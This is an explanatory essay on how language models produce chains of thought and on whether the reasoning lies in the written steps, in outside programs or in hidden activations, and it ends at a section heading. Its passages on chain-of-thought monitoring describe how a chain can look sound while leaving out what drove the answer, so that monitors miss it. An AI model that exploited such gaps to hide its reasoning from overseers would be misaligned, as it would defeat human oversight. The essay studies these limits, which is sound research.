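# Where reasoning happens in language models: token prediction, written chains of thought and hidden computation

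## How a language model produces a chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all are transformers, a design whose central operation, attention, combines information from different places in the text. Each run of the network produces only a list of probabilities. Chatbots and AI agents run the network thousands of times in a row, and the resulting text can be a working program or a correct solution to a competition mathematics problem.

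Many current systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text reads like a person working through the problem, but people disagree about where the reasoning takes place. It might happen in a process engineers have added on top of the predictor, in the written steps, or in numbers inside the network that never appear as text. The answer matters in practice. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI companies already read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. This can work only to the extent that the text is related to the computation.

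### Tokens and their probabilities

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and is usually a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens w₁ … wₜ₋₁, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and together form the next-token distribution.

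A whole text then has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This factorisation is exact for any probability distribution over texts, including that of texts a careful mathematician would write. Generating text one token at a time therefore does not by itself limit what a model could in principle produce.

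Suppose that after "The kettle is" a model gives "on" a probability of 0.4, then "the" 0.5, then "stove" 0.2. The three-token continuation has probability 0.04. Longer texts have much smaller products, which makes them hard to compare, so researchers use an average per token, the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the probability of the text raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of tokens. For the kettle example it is about 2.9, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had picked among three equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Engineers make a base model by adjusting the network's weights to lower its perplexity on an enormous body of text. Perplexity gives every token equal weight, so a model can predict prose very well and still miss the one digit that makes a sum correct.

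### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the equations. The account below follows that paper but omits some details, such as a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

The network begins by turning each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It looks up a vector for the token and adds a vector for the token's position in the text (the embedding):

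xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i)

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention. From every vector xᵢ it computes three more, by multiplying xᵢ with three matrices of learned weights: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

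αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

Here m is the length of the key vectors. Position i receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, multiplied by one more matrix. In a language model, j and l run only up to i, so each token uses information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "23 − 20 =", information about 23 or 20 can reach the position of the equals sign only through attention. A layer usually performs this computation several times in parallel, with different matrices.

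A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The layer adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network to the vector it received, then passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into the next-token distribution. The intermediate vectors are called hidden activations, and users don't see them.

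A transformer is a connectionist system, which means it stores its knowledge in the numerical strengths of connections among many simple units. Training sets these strengths from examples. A symbolic system, such as a classical theorem prover, instead stores explicit rules and applies them to symbols.

### The sampling loop

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) calls the network alone the "bare-bones" model and points out that it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. In a chatbot, that system consists of two loops. The inner loop runs the network, draws a token from the probability distribution it outputs, appends that token to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies. People use "language model" for both the network and the whole system, which can cause disagreements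 about whether language models reason.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the inner loop as a recursion:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's input, M is a forward pass followed by the draw of one token, and ⊕ means "append". The forward pass always yields the same distribution for a given text. Only the draw is random, and software can remove that randomness by always taking the most likely token. With random draws, two runs on the same question can produce quite different chains of thought.

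Since every position draws only on earlier ones, the keys and values computed for old tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The software stores them (the "KV cache") and computes only what belongs to the newest token, instead of running the entire network over the entire text again. As Levy and colleagues stress, this store carries no information beyond what the network could recompute from the tokens. But the stored keys and values come from hidden activations and are used in processing later tokens, so intermediate results that were never written down can still affect the computation many tokens later. A stored value from layer 20 is read at layer 20, so it cannot feed into lower layers. Only a token that has been drawn and appended to the text starts again from the bottom layer.

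### From scratchpads to reasoning models

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so an easy question and a hard one pass through equally many stages before the model produces the next token. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, thought this partly explained why models of the time could write simple programs but failed to add long numbers. Without changing the network's design, they trained models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then gives the answer, 86.

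Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits. Models that used a scratchpad learned to do this once they were large enough, while models without one failed at every size tried, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable weights). On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely and the others improved with size. Evaluating polynomials was harder. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four examples, got 20.1% correct with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. The method also needed enough training data. With only 374 human-written programs to learn from, models that traced a program line by line predicted its output correctly 5% of the time, against 10% for models that answered directly.

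Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models needed no such training. They put a few problems in the prompt, with solutions written out in ordinary sentences, and the model imitated the format. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the final answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, chains of thought more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and did worse than they did without a chain.

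Wei and colleagues also tried putting the chain after the answer, and accuracy fell to about what it was without a chain. This is expected, since later tokens cannot affect one the model has already sampled. Wei and colleagues called the chain an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

The next step was to train models to write chains that work. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a chain of thought and an answer. Simple rules gave a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the chain between the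 right markers. Each output then got an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, then, ignoring the formatting reward, each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right outputs, including those in the chain of thought, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. The reward doesn't measure whether the steps are sound.

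During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The chains also became hard to read, sometimes switching between English and Chinese partway through. For the version it released as R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Models of this kind are now called reasoning models. They generate text by the same forward pass and the same loop as before, though this does not settle whether the training adds a separate component.

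Outsiders often cannot see the chain of thought itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic's interface could return the full text or a model-written summary, and for some models it omitted the reasoning by default. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may drop the original's hedges and changes of direction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they did not test this.

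### The answer as a sum over chains

Because the chain is drawn at random, a reasoning model's probability of giving answer a to question q has to take in every chain c that it might have written:

p(a | q) = Σ p(c | q) × p(a | q, c), summing over all chains c

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the chain, which is itself a product of the probabilities of each step. The second is the probability of the answer given the chain. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treated the chain as a hidden variable in this way, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) based a training method on the same sum.

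Take the cafeteria again, with invented numbers. Say the model's first step is "23 − 20 = 3" with probability 0.75, a slip, "23 − 20 = 13", with probability 0.15, and "23 + 6 = 29" with probability 0.10. After the correct subtraction it writes "3 + 6 = 9" with probability 0.96 and "3 + 6 = 8" with probability 0.04. The other two openings have only one continuation each. That makes four chains:

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of answering 9 after it | Product |
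|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.713 |
| 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 8 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 23 − 20 = 13, 13 + 6 = 19 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, 29 − 20 = 9 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The products add up to about 0.82. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this number from the probability that the same model gives the right answer when it must reply at once, which might be 0.30. A real model has far too many possible chains to sum over, so researchers sample some and count how many end in the answer. Bürger and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer with a chain this way, and read the probability without one directly from the next-token distribution.

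Two of the four chains reach 9 by different routes, so the answer alone does not show which one the model wrote. In the second row, the chain ends in 8, but the model still answers 9 one time in ten. This is possible because the answer depends on the question q as well as the chain c. When the network computes the answer token, it can still attend to the original 23, 20 and 6. The formula does not specify whether the network got the answer from the chain, the question, or both.

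### Faithful, plausible, load-bearing, monitorable

A chain of thought is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction before reasoning models existed, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), for explanations of language software in general. Their example was a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction. They argued that people evaluating an explanation can only measure its plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also held that every explanation simplifies, so faithfulness comes in degrees and perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. Li and colleagues give a stricter test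 for a single step, which requires that the hidden activations encode the step's content and that this encoding help cause the output.

Written steps are load-bearing if altering or removing them changes the answer. To test this, one replaces the chain c in the sum with an edited version and checks whether p(a | q, c) changes. In the invented example, changing the last 9 to an 8 lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.10, so the answer depends heavily on that step.

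A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that an observer, either a person or another model, can work out specified facts about the model's behaviour by reading it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that this depends on the monitor as well as the chain, so a more capable monitor can make the same chain more monitorable. It also depends on the fact in question. For monitoring by people, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer).

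A chain of thought can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the cafeteria prompt includes a note with the correct answer. The model writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" and answers 9. An experimenter changes the last step to 8, and the answer is still 9. When the experimenter deletes the note, the answer is wrong. The chain was plausible, but it was neither load-bearing nor faithful, and a monitor checking it for signs that the model had used the note would have found none. Conversely, a chain that switches between English and Chinese might be an accurate record but fail to convince a reader who knows only one of those languages.

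A model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues studied difficult medical diagnoses for which the model's probability of answering correctly was below 1% without the chain. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers it reached with the chain, and the chains almost never mentioned this influence. A monitor can also accept false reasoning because it is plausible, even when the monitor has the reference answer. Li and colleagues gave three language models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. The analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. All three models accepted this false claim. A human expert rejected the analysis because the functions that measure the string and the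 ones that copy it stop at the same null character.

### Four views of where the reasoning happens

Some researchers hold that the network only predicts tokens, and that reasoning is a further process added by training or surrounding software. Others hold that the written steps are the reasoning, because a hard problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass can perform. A third group agrees that the model needs the written steps but regards them as working memory, which need not explain anything to a human reader. Still others think the reasoning happens in the hidden activations, and that the written chain is a partial and sometimes misleading by-product.

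## The view that the network predicts tokens and reasoning is added on top

The definition of a language model mentions only tokens and their probabilities, not premises, rules or conclusions. Some researchers infer that when a system built on such a model reasons, the reasoning must come from something added to the model, such as worked examples in the prompt, a program that runs the model many times, or a separate checker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides the subject this way. It describes a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and calls the art of using such models to solve specific tasks "harness engineering".

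### An older argument about association

The idea that reasoning requires something beyond prediction is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks of associations do not by themselves explain why people reason systematically.

They compared two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a connectionist network with a node for "A and B" and a node for A, in which activity in the first node excites the second. The other is a classical, symbolic machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains A as a part, and the machine's rule uses that part. The network's node for "A and B" has no parts, and its label helps a human reader but doesn't affect how the network runs.

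The classical machine can take apart conjunctions of any length with one rule, but the network needs a connection for each case. An engineer could therefore build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that handles only premises with an odd number of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that minds don't have such gaps. Nobody can infer that John went to the store from a sentence that names two or four people who went, yet fail when it names three. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this tendency of related abilities to come together systematicity.

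They accepted that a network could behave systematically, since an engineer can always add the missing connections, but they objected that nothing in the design ensures this. A theory of the mind would need a further mechanism to ensure it, and the only one they knew of was a symbolic system. In a footnote that applies almost directly to token prediction, they wrote that association can do no more than build a model of regularities in experience by "altering the probabilities of transitions among mental states". They added that the philosopher David Hume, who explained thought by association, had "cheated" by also assuming an active imagination that takes ideas apart and recombines them. Hume's imagination can join a horse and a horn into a unicorn, which association alone could not do.

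Connectionists disputed the claim that a network's states cannot have parts. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), described a way to store a structured expression as one pattern of activity across many units. The method separates the roles in a structure from the items that fill them, and gives each a vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, it multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of products written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

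s = Σ f ⊗ r, summing over all the filler–role pairs in the structure

Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Then the two sentences become:

| Sentence | Sum of products | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| The girl loves John | girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

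One can find the lover in the first sentence by multiplying each row of its grid by the lover vector, adding the products and dividing by 2. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John, although no single number in either grid stands for him. The same operation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. A network that can store one sentence this way has all the vectors it needs to store the other.

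This answers the claim that a network's states cannot have parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the parts cause what the system does next. Smolensky described a network that could bind fillers to roles and recover them, so it is possible to meet this requirement. His example doesn't settle whether a network that learns from examples will come to work this way.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review tests of how well transformers generalise to new combinations and structures. To rule out memorised answers, researchers use artificial data in which, for example, a word appears only as a subject during training and only as an object in the test. Standard transformers handle new combinations of familiar pieces almost perfectly. At first they failed almost completely on structures absent from training, such as more deeply nested phrases, but they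 improved significantly once researchers removed misleading quirks from the data.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated tasks, each requiring it to infer the rules of a miniature language from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* treats the 1988 challenge as met or nearly met, and quotes Smolensky calling the result a "breakthrough". Critics cited by Millière and Buckner found that the model still failed on trivial variations and on more repetitions than its training had included.

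Lake and Baroni kept the transformer architecture but changed the training, so any systematicity in their model came from its training exercises rather than a symbolic module. This weakens the case for adding a separate mechanism, though Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that a network that reasons systematically may be a classical system built from connectionist parts. Millière and Buckner say it is unsettled whether transformers are such systems.

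### What words come next

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, made a related division for modern systems. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's account, the network predicts which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. It performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return with "the Shire", even though people distinguish a historical fact from a nursery rhyme and a novel. Shanahan concluded that the bare network has no beliefs, because it has no way to check its words against the world.

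This objection does not apply to reasoning. Logic is content-neutral, so an argument can be valid whatever it is about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see this without knowing what the words mean. Shanahan therefore thought it was harder to settle whether language models reason than whether they have beliefs.

A correct conclusion is weak evidence of inference, however. A good model of text will complete "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, therefore" correctly because the continuation is famous. Nonsense words prevent the model from relying on a familiar sentence, but Shanahan pointed to a more general shortcut. If a prompt shows "brink, brank" turning into "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" into "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack", the most likely continuation is "cruck", because human text contains many series whose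 members follow one pattern. Shanahan explained chain-of-thought prompting in the same way. The examples in the prompt contain several steps of argument, so the likely continuation does too.

A language model can complete a rule of logic as it completes other patterns, but Shanahan argued that it lacks a guarantee that the patterns preserve truth. For example, a prompt might read "All squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is splonky, therefore". The premises don't settle whether Gilfred is a squirgle, but people often make this kind of mistake, so "Gilfred is a squirgle" could easily be a likely continuation. A theorem prover would not write it, because it adds a statement only when a valid rule produces that statement from earlier ones.

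Shanahan called such a prover faithful to logic. The causes of each new line match the premises that justify it, so a person can trust the result without checking every line. Fodor and Pylyshyn had likewise required that the structure of an expression cause what happens next. Shanahan saw two ways a language model could meet this standard. Engineers could embed the model in an algorithm with the right causal structure, or researchers could examine the network's internals and find that it had learned a mechanism with that structure. Shanahan favoured caution until someone found such a mechanism, but did not rule out that one exists.

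### Programs around a predictor

The simplest program that engineers put around a model counts votes. Self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws several chains of thought for the same question and returns the answer that most of them reach. Take a question for which the model can write only three chains:

| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 7 |
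| B | 0.3 | 9 |
| C | 0.3 | 9 |

With the same predictor, a program that follows the likeliest chain returns 7, while a vote over many samples returns 9, because the total probability of 9 is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With three samples, 9 wins the vote with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65. With 25 samples, this rises to about 0.85.

Majority voting over sampled chains of thought in effect estimates the model's probability for each answer, summed over all the chains that lead to it. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, voting makes the system more likely to return that answer, and adding votes makes it more likely still. The counting step does none of the problem's arithmetic or logic and cannot tell a sound chain from a bad one, so it is hard to call it the part that reasons. Voting improves on a single chain only when the model's errors are scattered across different answers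 and its correct chains agree.

In *Language Model Cascades*, also from 2022, Dohan and colleagues gave a general description of such arrangements. A cascade is a probabilistic program whose variables are pieces of text, with a language model supplying the probability of each piece given others. The smallest example has a question, a chain and an answer. One can add a variable for whether a checker approves the chain, then ask which answer is likeliest given that it does. Suppose a checker approves chain A with probability 0.9, and chains B and C with probability 0.2 each. Among approved chains, the share that ends in 7 is

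(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

Now the system returns 7 again. The checker may be another run of the same language model, so the cascade adds an arrangement of runs but not necessarily a new source of knowledge.

Creswell and Shanahan developed selection-inference to give the arrangement a logical form. The program divides each step of reasoning in two. A selection step picks a few of the available statements, and an inference step writes what follows from them. The program adds the new statement to the list and repeats the process. Suppose the list contains "All squirgles are splonky", "Gilfred is a squirgle", "Everything splonky floats" and "Some kettles are blue". The selection step could pick the first two, and the inference step would then write "Gilfred is splonky". In the next round, the program combines this with "Everything splonky floats"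 and gets "Gilfred floats".

In their 2022 version, the selection step can only point to statements already on the list, so it cannot invent a premise. The inference step receives the selected statements but not the question, so it cannot tailor its conclusion to the question. A reader can therefore see which premises each conclusion came from. Shanahan cites this work as a way to give a system the causal structure of a proof. But a language model still writes each conclusion, so a conclusion can be false or fail to follow from its premises.

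LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, also does not rely on the model to judge correctness. It is mainly a planning method, for example for finding an order in which to move blocks to form a particular stack. The language model proposes a plan, and an outside verifier checks it against a formal description of the allowed actions and the goal. If the plan fails, the program adds the verifier's criticism to the prompt and runs the model again. When the verifier is sound, every plan it accepts is correct for the problem as described, no matter how the model produced it.

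A verifier can make a poor predictor useful. If a model proposes a correct plan only 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, then at least one of 50 attempts will be correct with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. A vote among the attempts would probably discard that plan. However, someone must write the rules of the problem in a form that software can check, which is feasible for stacking blocks but much harder for career advice. The verifier also cannot supply a correct plan if the model never proposes one.

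A component outside the language model can provide facts as well as checks. SayCan, a robot system that Shanahan discusses, uses a language model to score how useful each possible action would be for fulfilling a request, such as cleaning up a spill. The language model alone would recommend using a sponge even if none were within reach, so a separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether each action is feasible. The program combines the two estimates to choose an action.

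### Three meanings of "separate"

Someone who says that reasoning is separate from prediction may mean only that the two words belong to different descriptions of the same thing. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the example of the VAX, a computer of the time. Most of its programs ran one step after another, but electrically almost the entire machine was active at once. Both descriptions were accurate, and the program was not a separate part of the circuit. Similarly, a model can predict tokens and solve an equation in the same run, and distinguishing the two descriptions does not show where the equation is solved.

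A stronger claim is that different parts of a system do the reasoning and the prediction. This is plainly true of LLM-Modulo, where an engineer can remove the verifier or replace the predictor, leaving the other part unchanged, and measure what each contributes. The claim fits a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 much less well. When R1 runs in an ordinary sampling loop, it has no vote or verifier, and the loop appends tokens the same way it would for a poem. A program checked answers during training, but it is no longer used when R1 answers a user's question.

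The strongest claim is that the network's own weights contain machinery for reasoning that is separate from the machinery for predicting text. Only experiments on the network can test this. The success of an outside verifier is not evidence for the claim, since the verifier is useful because the network's own output is unreliable. The claim also does not follow from people being able to describe one system in two ways. Shanahan's 2022 argument supports building reasoning into a separate part of the system if one wants to trust the result, but it does not settle what the weights contain.

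### "Just" a next-token predictor

Shanahan had also written that many tasks requiring intelligence in people "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, took this as a clear statement of a popular view and argued that the view underrates the models. They accept that engineers train and judge the models on token prediction. But a user who wants a joke or advice will not be satisfied by any next token, and for that user the system is a teller of jokes or a source of advice. This is a good argument against calling prediction the only correct description. However, it does not show how the network produces the joke, and someone who believes that all the reasoning happens in an outside program could accept the argument.

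Shanahan largely agreed with the complaint. In a clarification published the same year, Shanahan rejected the reductionist reading and wished the sentence had said "cast as next-token prediction" instead of "reduced to" it. Shanahan explained that the paper was meant to ask, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, when it is appropriate to use a word such as "belief", and that the answer depends on the system. We ordinarily use the word for something that can find out a fact and then act differently, but a simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot and look whether it is full. The word needs fewer caveats for a system that can take in images, run code or control a robot. The clarification withdraws any suggestion that a token predictor cannot be intelligent, but the 2022 point about trusting a token predictor's arguments does not depend on that suggestion.

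The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that AI companies do more than train models to predict text. Some readers replied that the further training was just an extra layer on a machine that basically ran on next-token prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander (2026) argued that this reply confuses the task that shaped a system with the way the system works. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person adding numbers is thinking about numbers. The analogy is closer still if, as an influential theory in neuroscience holds, brains learn by predicting what their senses will receive next. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

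Even when the task is to predict a token, the method can be elaborate. Alexander cites work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the network represents quantities such as the position in a line geometrically and compares them by rotation. So the mechanism can't be inferred from the training task. Alexander's further claim that the workings of both people and AI systems look like "good, normal thinking" goes beyond the analogy, which would apply equally to a network full of unreliable shortcuts.

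Millière and Buckner argue that this view rests on the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because it was trained to minimise prediction errors. They also reject the idea that models merely look up stored text, since models can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that was not in their training data. They take more seriously the suspicion that models succeed mainly on problems close to their training examples.

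Shao and Cheng (2025) defend a form of this suspicion in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*. They argue that telling a model to think step by step restricts it to text that resembles worked solutions, and that such text often happens to end in correct answers. They define real reasoning as requiring, among other things, the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. They expect a model that adds three-digit numbers by imitating familiar carrying steps to fail in a radically different notation, because it could not derive the new rules from first principles.

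They ran no experiments, and their example is weaker than it looks because a person could not derive the rules of an unknown notation from nothing either. A fair test would supply a few examples and ask the model to work out the remaining cases. Lake and Baroni did roughly this with miniature languages, and a transformer with suitable training matched people. Their result shows that training on sequences can produce more than the repetition of familiar procedures, though it does not establish that large commercial models also match people.

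### When the model no longer describes a body of text

Shanahan wrote in 2022 that the network returns probabilities for the next token, and that these probabilities model the distribution of tokens in human language. In a footnote, Shanahan added that a network given further training is still such a model, only "slightly perturbed". This was a reasonable description for the examples given, which were methods for making chatbots less toxic.

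This view is much less convincing for reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and its chains ran to thousands of tokens and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Hardly anyone writes like that, so these chains are unlikely to be the most probable continuation of a problem in human text. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that training after the first stage optimises a model for functions other than predicting text. The network still outputs a probability for each next token, but "predicting tokens" now describes only the format of the output, because the probabilities reflect what earned rewards as well as what people write.

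Suppose the correct answer in the voting example is 9, and an engineer trains the model with a reward for each chain that ends in 9. The probability of chain A might fall from 0.4 to 0.02, while B and C rise to 0.49 each. A single sample would then give 9 with probability 0.98, which is higher than a vote over 25 samples achieved before training. The improvement no longer depends on a separate counting program. It is now in the model's weights, so an engineer can't simply delete it. The new probabilities would be the same whether training had built a distinct component for reasoning or had only made the model more likely to use abilities it already had.

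## The view that the written steps are the reasoning

R1-Zero's chains of thought may have grown so long during training because the model could not solve hard problems without the extra text. When a problem takes more successive operations than the network's layers allow, the model has to spread them over several forward passes, and the tokens it writes carry results from the end of one pass to the start of the next. On this view, the reasoning on a hard problem has to pass through the text.

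### A ball under five cups

A ball starts under the third of five cups in a row. Eight swaps follow, each between two cups. The numbers in the table are positions in the row.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Place of the ball afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 and 3 | 1 |

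A model that writes down the last column as it goes needs only the previous place and the next swap at each step. There are 5 places and 10 possible swaps, so 50 memorised cases cover every step, however long the list is. One forward pass can easily look up the right case.

A model that must answer at once has a harder job, because a swap moves the ball only if the ball is at one of the two swapped places at that moment. The seventh swap moves the ball because the ball has reached place 4 by then. If the first swap had exchanged places 1 and 3 instead, the ball would have been at place 1 before the seventh swap. The seventh swap would not have moved it, and it would have been at place 3 by the end of the sequence.

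Some long lists are different. If the cups stood in a circle and each instruction moved the ball some number of places clockwise, the order wouldn't matter. One could add the numbers, divide by five and take the remainder.

Swaps also allow a shortcut, though a weaker one. Swaps 1 and 2 together send a ball from place 1 to 2, from 2 to 1, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 3, and leave a ball at 4 alone. One can work this out without knowing where the ball is, and combine the other three pairs of swaps at the same time. A second round combines the four results into two, and a third combines those into one, which sends a ball from place 3 to place 1. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten, and each doubling of the list adds one more. With this method, a long enough list will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

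### What one forward pass can compute

There might be a cleverer method that needs the same number of rounds for every list. Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are made of gates that take in zeros and ones and output a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another.

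TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Each input length n has its own circuit. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow with n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that a very large team of simple processors can solve in a fixed number of rounds.

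A transformer that answers at once falls inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved this result before building on it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The result assumes that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, just enough to number the positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Averaging over many positions, as attention does, requires MAJORITY gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer prompt makes the whole circuit wider but not deeper.

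Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers, and adding up a long list of them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the models that Nye and colleagues trained could not add eight-digit numbers without a scratchpad. Circuits of fixed depth can do such sums, so the models must have been too small or training must have failed to find a way to do them.

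The cup problem probably lies outside TC0. In 1986, Barrington proved that combining a list of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow in depth with the logarithm of n, as the number of rounds does in the pairing method. Tracking one ball is no easier, because five copies of a circuit that did it, one for each starting place, would give the whole rearrangement. So if TC0 circuits could track the ball through lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. The argument requires at least five cups, since TC0 circuits can track a ball among four.

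### What written steps add

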